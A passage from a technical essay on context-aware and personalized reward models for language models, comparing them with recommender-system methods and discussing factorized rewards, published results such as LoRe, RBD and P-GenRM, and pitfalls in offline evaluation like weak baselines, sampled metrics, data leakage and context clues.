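where s² is the variance of each group and n its size. If a museum has 12 ratings in rain with a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and 20 other ratings with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0, t is 2.5. With a threshold of 2, the system would treat "museum in rain" and "museum otherwise" as two items. With the same averages but only three and five ratings, t is 1.2 and the museum stays whole.

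The threshold has to be stricter when there are many possible splits. Testing 59 conditions for each of 27,000 places takes about 1.6 million tests. Even if no condition mattered, a 5% significance level would produce about 80,000 splits if every test had enough data.

Most prompts occur only once, so the developer of a reward model would have to split classes of prompts rather than individual prompts. For example, the developer could use one reward function for all medical questions and split it only once the judgments of novices and experts clearly differ.

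### Offsets for contextual conditions

Splitting an item halves its data, even if most of what people like about it is the same in both conditions. Context-aware matrix factorization keeps the data together and learns only how much each condition changes the rating.

Ordinary matrix factorization gives every user u a short list of numbers, p(u), and every item i a list of the same length, q(i). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the user's predicted taste for the item, written p(u)·q(i). Baltrunas, Ludwig and Ricci (2011), in *Matrix factorization techniques for context aware recommendation*, extended this model to context. In its usual form, the prediction is

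rating = average(i) + b(u) + p(u)·q(i) + sum of the offsets for the current conditions,

where b(u) is the user's tendency to give high or low ratings. If the model predicts 3.4 for a museum without context, and the offsets are +0.6 for rain and +0.2 for being with children, the prediction for a rainy day with children is 4.2. An unknown factor simply adds nothing. That suits South Tyrol Suggests, whose users left most factors blank.

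The model can learn offsets at three levels of detail. For the app, one offset per condition requires 59 numbers. One for each combination of condition and item category requires 295, using five broad categories (accommodation, restaurants, attractions, events and public services). One for each combination of condition and individual item requires 1,593,000.

The more detailed versions need more ratings, which is why context adjustments for each film failed in the small dataset of Odić and colleagues.

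The version with the fewest parameters can't change a ranking, because it raises every item's score equally. In reward modeling, even a separate offset for each category of prompt cancels out, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The offset has to depend on some feature that differs between the responses, such as length or technical vocabulary. With ten such features and 59 conditions, the model would have to learn 590 offsets.

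Additive offsets also assume that rain has the same effect on every visitor, whether or not they have children along.

New users are a separate problem because they have no ratings from which to learn p(u). Braunhofer and colleagues extended the model with the user's age, gender and answers to a five-question personality test, so the app could personalize its first recommendations. The app also used personality to choose which places to ask the user to rate, favoring ones they had probably visited. This collected more ratings and improved recommendations more than another strategy did. A chatbot can avoid part of this problem because new users can judge any two responses it shows them, even if they haven't seen them before.

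### Tensors and factorization machines

A table of users, items and contexts has more than two dimensions, which makes it a tensor. Tensor factorization gives each condition its own list of numbers, just like users and items. In the simplest version, the prediction multiplies the corresponding entries of all the lists and adds up the products:

rating = Σ p_f(u) q_f(i) c_f(1) c_f(2) … c_f(14),

where f runs over the positions in the lists and c(1) to c(14) are the lists for the current conditions. With ten positions, the 59 conditions need 590 numbers.

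*Weighted Tensor Decompositions for Context-aware Collaborative Filtering* (2025) notes that there are many more ways to decompose a tensor than a matrix. A more flexible one, the Tucker decomposition, learns a separate weight for every combination of positions along the tensor's dimensions. Users, items and 14 factors make a 16-dimensional tensor. With two positions per dimension, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 weights, and with five there are about 153 billion.

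Factorization machines, which Steffen Rendle introduced in 2010, avoid this growth by modeling only pairs of facts. Each user, item and condition has a weight w and a list v, and the prediction is

score = w₀ + Σ w(a) + Σ v(a)·v(b),

where the last sum runs over all pairs of facts in the current case. The model can estimate how rain affects a museum that nobody has rated in rain. It learns the list for rain from other places and the list for the museum from other weather. With ten positions, the conditions need 59 × 11 = 649 numbers, far fewer than one offset per condition and place.

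When the user and the situation are fixed, every term that doesn't involve the item cancels out. The lead of item A over item B becomes

lead = w(A) − w(B) + [v(A) − v(B)] · [v(user) + Σ v(condition)].

The difference w(A) − w(B) is the part of the lead that is the same for every user in every situation. The user and the conditions change the lead in the same way, by adding to the list that multiplies the difference between the items. A reward model can use this formula if it computes v(A) and v(B) from the text of the responses. Reward modeling researchers have so far mostly used such factorizations for differences between people, but the mathematics would be the same for differences between situations.

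*General factorization framework for context-aware recommendations* (2014) concentrates on purchases and page views, from which a system can only infer dislike indirectly, for example from a short visit to a page. In reward modeling, a preference pair is more informative about dislike because it identifies the rejected response. If the logs contain only "thumbs up" clicks, however, a reward model also has to infer dislike indirectly.

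### Factorized reward models

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, starts from an existing reward model that turns a prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, e. It learns K reward functions that all users share (the basis), and each user has K weights for combining them:

reward = e · V w(u),

where V is a table of 4,096 × K numbers. The user's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Separate linear reward functions for 1,000 users would need 4,096,000 parameters. With K = 8, LoRe needs 32,768 for the basis and 8,000 for the users, about 1% as many. For a new user, it keeps the basis fixed and fits only the eight weights.

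In the published results on PRISM, with fewer than four training examples per user, LoRe was correct 71.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a single Bradley–Terry model shared by all users. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by 40 annotators, LoRe scored 65.6% against the shared model's 60.0% with 100 examples from each training annotator, and 66.5% against 63.7% with 150. Its lead on the summaries therefore halved, from 5.6 to 2.8 percentage points, as the shared model got more data.

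These figures are no longer reliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that LoRe's published code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list. This put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected responses, so a model could identify them by their brackets. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides identically, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. The code also used an arbitrary internal direction where it should have used the original model's scoring direction. The LoRe team confirmed in correspondence that the formatting error affected their reported accuracies. The 98% figure also differs from the published PRISM figure, so the size of the error in each published result is still unclear.

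*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula but starts the fitting from a singular value decomposition. Learning the basis and the weights together is unstable because the reward depends on their product. For example, doubling every basis function and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged.

The method first arranges the judgments in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition finds the pattern across users and pairs that explains as much of the table as possible, then the pattern that explains as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. The strongest patterns provide the starting values for the basis functions and user weights. Training then adjusts both to fit the judgments, with a penalty on large user weights. Without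 the decomposition or the penalty, results varied much more from run to run. With 40 judgments per user, using more than about six basis functions improved results little.

The system asks a new user to compare the pair of responses it is least certain about. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The decomposition needs several people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM participants did not do. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models add 50 simulated judgments per prompt, so their PRISM results are not evidence about the original participants. They also tested the system with 28 volunteers, learning each person's weights from 15 choices. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred a personalized answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

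**More raters or more examples.** Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, independently developed a similar model at Google DeepMind. They also derived a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss in the whole population. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of examples from each. For a fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

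(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the average variance of the loss among one rater's examples, and B is the variance of the average loss from one rater to another. More examples per rater shrink W/n but leave B unchanged. Only more raters can bring the whole bound to zero. With δ = 0.05 and the invented values W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, the bound is:

| Raters | Examples per rater | Largest likely gap |
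|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.044 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.014 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.012 |

The first, third and fourth rows all use 3,000 examples. For a fixed number of examples, the bound is lowest with one example per rater, but that would be a poor way to learn individual tastes, because a single choice reveals almost nothing about how a rater differs from everyone else. The bound measures how well the training data represent the population, not how well the model can personalize. Barreto and colleagues also show that if all users agree, distinguishing between them doesn't improve the model and generally requires more data.

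The experiments used simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as length and the number of adverbs. From ten examples, the adapted model predicted new raters' choices correctly about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance with the same ten examples in the prompt.

Adapting the last layer of an ordinary reward model didn't help either. That model had learned its features from pooled judgments, without information about who made each one. If training on pooled data discards the features on which people differ, learning new weights for each user cannot recover them.

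### Learning from a user's history as text

A language model can also turn a user's past choices into a written description, which requires no user-specific weights. When Pitis and colleagues tested this with five invented profiles, descriptions inferred from two choices produced, on average, 40% of the improvement that the true profiles did, and descriptions inferred from 32 choices produced 85%.

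The averages hide large differences between the profiles:

| Profile | No profile | Inferred from 2 examples | Inferred from 32 examples | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 68.4% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 37.0% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Average | 52.8% | 63.7% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

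Without a profile, the model did worse than guessing for profiles 3 and 4 because its defaults went against those users' tastes. These two profiles gained 45 and 39 percentage points from 32 examples, while the other three gained between 7 and 14. Personal information helps most for people whose preferences differ strongly from the shared reward, so the average gain depends on how many such people a test includes.

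*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to records of real users. The model reads three of the user's earlier preference pairs and the current question, then writes a description of what this user probably wants in this situation. It turns the description into weighted criteria and uses them to score the responses. The description can change from one question to the next, because the same person may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation.

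P-GenRM also borrows from recommendation by grouping similar users. In its best setting, it writes 16 sets of criteria from the user's own history and one from the history of each of eight similar users. It averages the scores within each group and adds the two averages. These are the results for the version with eight billion parameters:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley–Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
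| P-GenRM, one set of criteria | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own and 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| P-GenRM, only 8 from similar users | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Similar users helped as a supplement but not as a replacement. Increasing their number from 8 to 16 removed the benefit, probably because the additional users were less similar.

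P-GenRM's score also depended on the amount of history. On Chatbot Arena, it scored 59.8% with one earlier pair, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With fewer than three pairs, it did worse than the shared model. Zhang and colleagues also tested two earlier personalized methods, VPL and PAL, which scored below the shared model on both datasets.

### Separating the shared reward from personal terms

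A personalized model can beat an older reward model simply by fitting the new population better on average. To find out whether the personal part contributes anything, Eldagla and colleagues divided each user's weights into a shared part and a deviation:

reward = e · V(w̄ + δ(u)).

Here w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ(u) is how user u differs from it. The method, called Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), fits both together, with separate penalties on the size of the shared reward and the size of the deviations. Weights can be negative, so one user can reward a quality that another penalizes. Setting every δ(u) to zero leaves only the shared reward, and the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the personal terms contributed.

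They tested it on 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 preference pairs each:

| Model | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | – | 0.64 |
| LoRe, corrected code | 0.995 | 0.61 |
| RBD | 0.725 | 0.67 |

LoRe had memorized its training pairs. RBD improved on the original model by three percentage points, but none of the improvement came from the personal terms. Removing all of them changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across runs.

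Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the penalty had suppressed real differences. Removing it did not change the result, and neither did looking only at the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs.

Fitting individual deviations didn't help new users either. For 60 annotators who had taken no part in training, the shared reward was correct 66.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the original model. Fitting a deviation to five of a new user's choices lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 gave 66.1%. The 1.2-point drop with five choices had an uncertainty of 1.3 points, so it isn't firm evidence of harm, but none of the four sample sizes tested improved accuracy.

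A shared reward trained on one dataset did not transfer well to another. In a separate fit, a shared reward trained on Community Alignment reached 70.5% on pairs from that dataset, while one trained on PRISM reached only 59.8% on the same pairs, below the original model's 63.6%. The two datasets differ in their participants, their prompts and how participants gave their judgments. These differences affected prediction far more than the personal terms did within one dataset.

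### What the null result can show

A method may find no personal preferences because it cannot detect them. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users whose tastes conflicted on 37% of the distinct response pairs. On these data, a single shared reward was correct 52% of the time, while each user's own reward was correct 91% of the time.

They also removed any existing preference along one direction of e from the PRISM data, then added a strong artificial one that was opposite for two groups of users. With 15 pairs per user, test accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Their method would therefore have found a large, consistent division of this kind between users if Community Alignment or PRISM contained one.

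The test could have missed weaker preferences. The smallest planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two responses and had only two versions, while real tastes are probably subtler and more varied. Average accuracy can also hide gains for a minority of annotators. If ten of the 200 annotators gained ten percentage points each and the others gained nothing, overall accuracy would rise by only half a point.

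The list of numbers e may also lack the necessary information, because it came from a reward model trained on pooled judgments. Barreto and colleagues found that adapting on top of such features gave no benefit. Planting a signal directly in e shows that the method can find a preference that e represents, but not whether the reward model had already discarded the features that matter to real people.

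The most important limit here is that δ(u) stays the same in every situation. Someone might prefer short answers by one point at work and thorough answers by one point at home. If half of their questions come from each place, their average deviation is zero, even though context completely predicts their preferences. A null result for personal terms therefore doesn't rule out large effects of context. Neither dataset records the situation in enough detail to test this.

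### Why other studies find a personal gain

The studies that report gains differ from this one in whose preferences they used and what they compared.

| Study | Users | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis and colleagues | Five invented profiles | Same model without a profile | 76.2% against 52.8% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | GPT-4o's default answers | 67% of comparisons won |
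| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM | 720 users, filtered data | Shared Bradley–Terry model | 65.3% against 63.3% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 200 annotators with at least 50 pairs | Same model without personal terms | No gain |

Simulated users have strong, consistent tastes because researchers designed them that way. Filtering the data has a similar effect. P-GenRM's benchmark keeps data that its creators judged challenging and suitable for personalization. Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as users, and kept only examples on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. Such tests show that a method works where people differ, but they overstate the gain for an ordinary population.

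The test used real volunteers and wrote each one answers to suit the weights learned from their choices. This avoids a problem with existing datasets, where the two responses may not differ in anything the user cares about, so even a correct profile couldn't predict the choice. But the personalized answers were compared with GPT-4o's default answers. If most volunteers preferred more concise answers, making everyone's answers more concise would also have beaten the default. Also giving each volunteer an answer written for the group's average weights would have separated the effect of personalization from the effect of a change most people liked.

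The best evidence of a gain on recorded choices by real users comes from P-GenRM, which beats the shared model on PRISM by 2.0 points, about two and a half standard errors. However, unlike the Bradley–Terry model, P-GenRM writes out its reasoning before it scores, so some of the advantage may come from that reasoning rather than from information about the user. P-GenRM does poorly when given only similar users' histories, which suggests that the content of the history does matter. The history may help partly by providing information about the situation, since earlier choices may come from the same conversation.

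Personalization helps when people disagree strongly, when the responses differ in ways that matter to them, and when the model can read their history as text. It has not helped with ordinary annotators when each person is given one fixed set of weights. A developer should therefore assume that personal terms add nothing until there is evidence that they do.

### Adding terms only when the data support them

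The working rule is to fit the shared reward first, shrink each deviation from it toward zero, and keep the deviations only if they improve predictions on held-out data.

Shrinking means using only part of an observed deviation when it rests on few judgments. Let τ² be the variance of the true deviations among users, and s² the variance that a single judgment contributes. The best estimate is then roughly

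deviation used = observed deviation × n / (n + s²/τ²).

If people are about evenly split, s² is about 4, so with τ = 0.5 the fraction is n/(n + 16). Suppose a user chose the shorter response in four of five pairs where the shared reward scores both responses equally. The observed lead is 1.39 points, but the model should use only 0.33, which predicts that the user will choose the shorter response 58% of the time. If the user had chosen it in 40 of 50 pairs, the model should use 1.05 points and predict 74%.

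The developer can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the observed deviations and subtracting the variance that chance alone would produce. If nothing is left, τ² is zero and the personal terms disappear. The penalty on deviations in RBD has the same purpose, and the developer sets its strength on validation data.

The same formula is a reason to add terms for situations before terms for users. Suppose 500 users provide 10,000 judgments, spread evenly over five situations, and τ is 0.5 at every level:

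| Term | Judgments available | Share of the observed deviation to use |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | 2,000 | 99% |
| User | 20 | 56% |
| User in a particular situation | 4 | 20% |

All 500 users contribute to the estimate for each situation, so it is reliable even though each person has made only 20 judgments. A system can therefore learn that people in a hurry prefer short answers long before it can learn that Ann prefers them when she is in a hurry.

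After adding each kind of term, the developer should compare three versions on held-out prompts: the shared reward alone, the reward with the correct user's or situation's terms, and the reward with terms from a different user or situation. The terms are worth keeping only if the correct ones beat both alternatives, because wrong terms can do harm even when the right ones don't improve on the shared reward. A new user starts with a deviation of zero and gets the shared reward for their situation until their own choices justify a different one.

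## Designing offline tests that show whether context helps

In an offline test, the developer hides some of the judgments people have already given, has the model predict them, and counts how often it is right. A context-aware model can do well on such a test for reasons unrelated to context, such as a badly tuned competitor or test data that are too similar to the training data. Recommender researchers have found these errors throughout their field. Adomavicius and Jannach (2014), in *Preface to the special issue on context-aware recommender systems*, listed evaluation among the topics that research on context had neglected in favor of new algorithms.

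### Comparing with a well-tuned general model

Researchers judge a new method against older ones, called baselines. If they run the baselines carelessly, almost any new method looks good. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 deep learning recommenders presented at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 and could reproduce the results of only seven. They then ran simple methods through the same tests, trying 35 settings for each. The simple methods often beat six of the seven, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

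One of the six, Collaborative Memory Networks, put the right item in its top five in 42% of test cases on the Epinions dataset. Recommending the same popular items to everyone did so in 54% of cases, but the original paper did not include that comparison. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural recommenders. Both studies cover papers from 2015 to 2018, so they don't show how common the problem is today.

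Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, found the same problem on MovieLens 10M, a widely used set of film ratings. The measure is root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical error in stars. Earlier papers had reported an RMSE of 0.8197 for Bayesian matrix factorization, which made it one of the worst methods. When Rendle and colleagues set it up carefully, its RMSE fell to 0.7633, slightly below the best result from five years of newer methods (0.7634).

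Adding the time of each rating, a context factor, then lowered the error to 0.7587. This was an improvement of 0.005, compared with 0.056 from careful setup. A researcher who compared the model that used time with the carelessly run baseline would have overstated the benefit of context about thirteenfold.

Significance tests don't catch this error. One paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for the badly run baseline, but that figure measures how much results vary within one setup, not whether the setup is good. Rendle and colleagues recommend shared benchmarks on which researchers get credit for improving old methods. In the Netflix Prize, a public competition to predict film ratings, entrants lowered the error of plain matrix factorization from 0.9094 to 0.8985 just by running it better.

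For a context-aware reward model, the right baseline is a general reward model trained on the same judgments without context and tuned with the same effort. The results of Pitis and colleagues on Reward Bench, a collection of 2,985 comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning, show why an off-the-shelf model isn't enough:

| Model | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral reward model | 81.8% | 83.3% |
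| The same after context training | 83.8% | 87.1% |

The best score is 5.3 points above the original model's score without context. But the additional training raised accuracy by 2.0 points even when the model received no context, so at most 3.3 points come from giving context to the trained model. The contribution may be smaller, because a model trained with contexts may do worse than usual without one. A model trained on the same examples with the contexts removed would settle the question, but Pitis and colleagues trained all four of their versions with contexts.

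If a test doesn't include the general reward model as a baseline, it can hide the fact that a method performs worse than the model it started from. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected LoRe's code in 2026, LoRe scored below its starting model.

### Choosing the competing responses

Ranking a full catalog for every test user takes a lot of computation, so many researchers have ranked the right item against only a small random sample of the others. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, showed with a small example that this shortcut can reverse the results. In their example, three recommenders each rank 10,000 items in five test cases, each with one right item. The score, average precision, is one divided by the right item's rank, averaged over the cases.

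| Recommender | Ranks of the right items | Score against all items | Score against 99 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

Recommender C is ten times better than the others on the full catalog but comes last on the random samples. An item at rank 100 has 99 better-ranked competitors among 9,999, but a random sample of 99 contains only about one of them, so Recommender A's mediocre results look excellent. In a test with real recommenders and MovieLens data, sampling made the worst recommender look best, and repeating the test would not have fixed this.

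A simple correction is to scale the sampled rank up to the full catalog. If the right item places second when ranked against 99 sampled items, its estimated rank in a catalog of 10,000 is about 1 + 9,999 × 1/99 = 102. This correction identifies the better recommender more often, although the estimates are noisier. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, developed better estimators, but noted that existing ones could still be quite inaccurate for the top few places, which matter most to users.

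*Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) reports that larger samples reduce the distortion, and advises against any sampling for small datasets. Sampling also affects the Epinions result above, because Krichene and Rendle list the paper on Collaborative Memory Networks among those that used it, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues kept each paper's original test procedure.

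The AUC, the share of other items that rank below the right one, stays the same on average when those items are sampled. Accuracy on preference pairs measures the same thing, so it too is a poor guide to which response ranks first among many. A response that ranks above 99% of the alternatives will rank above all of 99 randomly chosen ones only 37% of the time. A developer who plans to pick the best of 100 responses should therefore test the reward model on sets of 100.

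The choice of rejected responses also affects how much context can matter. If the rejected response is bad, a general reward model will score it lower in any situation. Context matters when both responses are good, so the test should pair responses of similar general quality, as Personalized RewardBench does.

### Separating training data from test data

Many offline tests let a recommender learn from events that happened after the choice it is predicting, which it could not do in use. If user A resembles user B and B resembles C, what C did in 2020 can influence the prediction of what A chose in 2015. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 85 papers from 2017 to 2019. About 54% split the data at random and 28% held out each user's last choice, and both methods leak information from the future. Only 12%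 split the data at a fixed date, which prevents the leak.

Ji and colleagues measured the effect using four recommenders and four datasets, each dataset covering ten years. They predicted the last choices of users who had stopped in year 5. They first trained on data through year 5, then added years 6 to 10 one at a time.

When trained on all ten years of data, including future data, the recommender NeuMF made 61,860 recommendations to Yelp users, and 5,205 of them (8%) were for places that nobody had yet reviewed at the time. Future data changed accuracy in both directions. The share of test users whose actual choice was among NeuMF's top 20 rose by between 40% and 66% on Amazon music, but fell by as much as 38% on Amazon electronics. Future data also changed the recommenders' ranking. On Amazon electronics, SASRec came last of four without future data and second with five years of it.

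The Amazon tests had only 829 and 652 users, so chance may explain part of these large changes. On MovieLens and Yelp, which had over 3,000 test users each, the changes ranged from −18% to +18%. Changes of this size can still reverse a comparison, and because their direction is unpredictable, nobody can correct for them afterwards.

When the data is split at a fixed date, a short test period contains few cases, and over a long one, tastes change while the model stays the same. Ji and colleagues therefore suggest replaying all the events in order, so that the model makes each prediction before it learns from later events. According to Adomavicius and Jannach, a 2014 survey by Pedro Campos, Fernando Díez and Iván Cantador of recommenders that use time as context showed that the choice of test conditions affects which recommender performs best.

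In reward modeling, the danger is usually a shared prompt or user rather than a later date. What the developer holds out determines which question the test answers:

| Held out | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| Single comparisons | Can the model fill gaps in records it already knows? |
| All comparisons for some prompts | Can it handle new questions? |
| All comparisons by some users | Can it serve new users? |
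| All comparisons under one contextual condition | Can it handle a situation absent from training? |
| An entire dataset | Does the skill carry over to data that someone else collected? |

Pitis and colleagues put each prompt in either the training set or the test set, never both. This is especially important for preference reversal pairs, where the same two responses appear in both contexts with opposite labels. If one half of a pair were in the training set, a model could memorize its label and get the other half wrong, or learn that the label always flips and get the other half right without using the context.

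Training and test examples can share a style even when they share no prompts. Pitis and colleagues added training examples from the makers of two test sets, Preference Bench and a collection of system prompts called Multifaceted Bench. Accuracy on those two tests rose by 4.6 and 7.6 percentage points, while the average gain on three tests from other sources was 0.2 points. A developer who reported only the first two tests would have mistaken familiarity with the data for better use of context.

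### Measuring how consistently people answer

People don't always give the same answer twice, and no model can predict changes that are due to chance. Researchers can measure these changes by asking the same people the same question again after a delay. Suppose each rating is a person's stable opinion plus an independent random error with variance v. The difference between two ratings then has variance 2v, while a recommender that predicted the stable opinion exactly would have an RMSE of √v. The lowest possible RMSE is therefore the root mean square difference between the two ratings, divided by √2. If that difference were one star on MovieLens, no recommender could achieve an RMSE below about 0.71. The best result of Rendle and colleagues, 0.7485, would then leave very little room for improvement.

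For a preference pair, someone who picks response A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

The best predictor always predicts the more likely choice, so its accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p. If p is 0.9, the person repeats their answer 82% of the time, and the highest possible accuracy is 90%.

Across many pairs, the average rate of agreement between annotators gives only a range for the ceiling on how often a general reward model can match individual labels. Pitis and colleagues cite 65% as a typical rate. If every pair divides people 77 to 23, the ceiling is 77%. If people agree completely on 30% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, it is 65%. A general reward model tested on such data therefore can't match more than about 77% of individual labels.

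A context-aware model can exceed that figure if some of the disagreement comes from differences in situation. A developer can check this before training anything by comparing how often two random people agree with how often two people in the same situation agree. In the novice and expert example, two random askers agree 50.4% of the time, and two from the same group agree 88.4% of the time. If the two rates were equal, expertise would have no effect on the choice, and no method of using it could help.

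Asking people the same question twice in the same situation helps show how much per-user terms could improve predictions. If one person's two answers agree no more often than two different people's answers do, per-user terms add nothing. The delay has to be long enough for people to forget their first answer, or they will look more consistent than they are. The researcher should also check that the situation is the same the second time.

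### How preference reversal pairs work

Preference reversal pairs make a test unsolvable without context, because the correct choice changes with the context while the prompt and the responses stay the same. A model without access to the context scores the same response higher both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right.

Pitis and colleagues built the main dataset of this kind in 2024 and called it RPR, for "reasonable preference reversal". GPT-4 Turbo did most of the work:

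1. Pitis and colleagues took prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and removed those with a single correct answer, which left 42,000.
2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo received six categories, such as "Scientific Rigor" or "Humor and Entertainment Value", and used them to write two specific criteria. It was not allowed to choose direct opposites, such as brevity and detail. It then wrote a response to suit each criterion, and both responses had to be good ones.
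3. GPT-4 Turbo checked every example against five requirements, with a warning that most would fail. About 32,000 prompts remained.
4. It wrote a scenario for each criterion, describing in at most 100 words why somebody might ask the question. The scenario was supposed to imply the criterion without stating it.
5. It checked the scenarios, and if either half of a pair failed, Pitis and colleagues dropped both.

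The final dataset had 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, about 27% of the original prompts. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion favors nutritional facts and history, and the second favors the economic effect on the food industry.

Pitis and colleagues checked the labels by judging the responses themselves, in random order and without seeing the labels. Their agreement of 95% or more shows that the labels follow from the contexts, but not that people who are really in those situations would choose the same way, or that the two situations are common. The filtering deliberately removed doubtful cases, so the dataset is easier than real use for any model that reads the context.

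Comparing scores with and without context shows what this test design achieves. Preference Bench also supplies a written criterion with each comparison, but the better response in a pair is usually better under any criterion.

| Model | RPR, no context | RPR, scenario | Preference Bench, no context | Preference Bench, criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 49.6% | 66.9% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
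| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 74.8% | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 51.6% | 81.1% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| Prometheus-2 | 50.3% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 95.1% |

Preference Bench can hardly show whether a model uses context, though it may be a fair test of general judgment. All nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested scored between 80% and 95% on it without context, and adding the criterion changed their accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.2 points. Prometheus-2, whose developers trained it on similar data, scores highest on Preference Bench but well below Llama 3 Instruct on RPR.

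If both halves of every RPR pair had been in the test, a reward model without context would have scored exactly 50%, apart from ties. The actual scores differ slightly from 50%, so the test probably used one half of each pair. Using both halves allows a stricter measure, the share of pairs where the model gets both halves right. A model that ignores the context gets 0% on this measure, and one that guesses at random gets 25%. An ordinary accuracy of 75% could come from a model that gets both halves right in 50% of pairs and ignores the context in the rest.

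### Contexts that give away the answer

Reversal pairs guarantee that a model needs the context, but the context may make the choice too easy. In the pineapple example, a program that counts shared words chooses the right essay under both criteria. The nutrition criterion shares four content words with the matching essay ("nutritional", "historical", "pineapple" and "pizza") and two with the other. The economic criterion shares five with its essay and two with the other. The scenario for the first essay also mentions nutritional information and historical context, although GPT-4 Turbo had instructions not to state the criterion. One example can't show how often word counting works across the dataset, but it is an easy baseline to run, and a reward model should clearly beat it before anyone credits the model with understanding situations.

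For Reward Bench, Pitis and colleagues wrote one context for each type of comparison. For dangerous requests, where the refusal is the correct choice, they wrote that the response refuses. Such a context resembles a system prompt by a developer who knows what the application needs, so it fairly tests whether a reward model follows instructions, but not whether it can work out what a situation requires.

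The contexts for the Chatbot Arena votes contain a less obvious clue. Even when GPT-4 Turbo didn't see the user's vote, it was told to decide which response should win and then write a criterion that would lead another judge to the same decision. With these contexts, GPT-4 Turbo's own accuracy as a judge rose from 72.0% to 77.1%. The contexts added no information about the user, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them from the same prompt and responses, so the gain must come from the comparison it made while writing them.

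To avoid such clues, whoever writes the context should see only the information the system will have when the question arrives. That may include the prompt and facts about the user, but not the responses or the label.

A judge may also score too well if it shares tendencies with the model that created the labels. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the RPR examples and was also one of the judges, but the results show no obvious advantage. It scored 6.3 points below Llama 3 Instruct on the scenarios. In another version of the test, GPT-4 Turbo had chosen responses on behalf of five invented users. As a judge, it matched 73.8% of those choices, while the context-trained Mistral model matched 80.3%.

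However, the procedure may have hidden any advantage GPT-4 Turbo gained from creating the labels. It saw both responses side by side when it labeled them, but as a judge it scored each response separately, and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random. The other judges rarely produced ties because their scores were finer-grained. A better check is to have people, or an unrelated model, relabel a sample of the test. If the judges then rank in a different order, the original labels favored one of them.

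### Calculating the headroom

The headroom of a test is the largest gain that context could produce on it. If p(c) is the share of askers in context c, P(c) the probability that they prefer A, and P the probability over all askers, then

headroom = Σ p(c) max[P(c), 1 − P(c)] − max[P, 1 − P].

This is the gain from asking a question, applied to a whole test. For the novices and experts, the gain is 0.936 − 0.544, or 39.2 percentage points.

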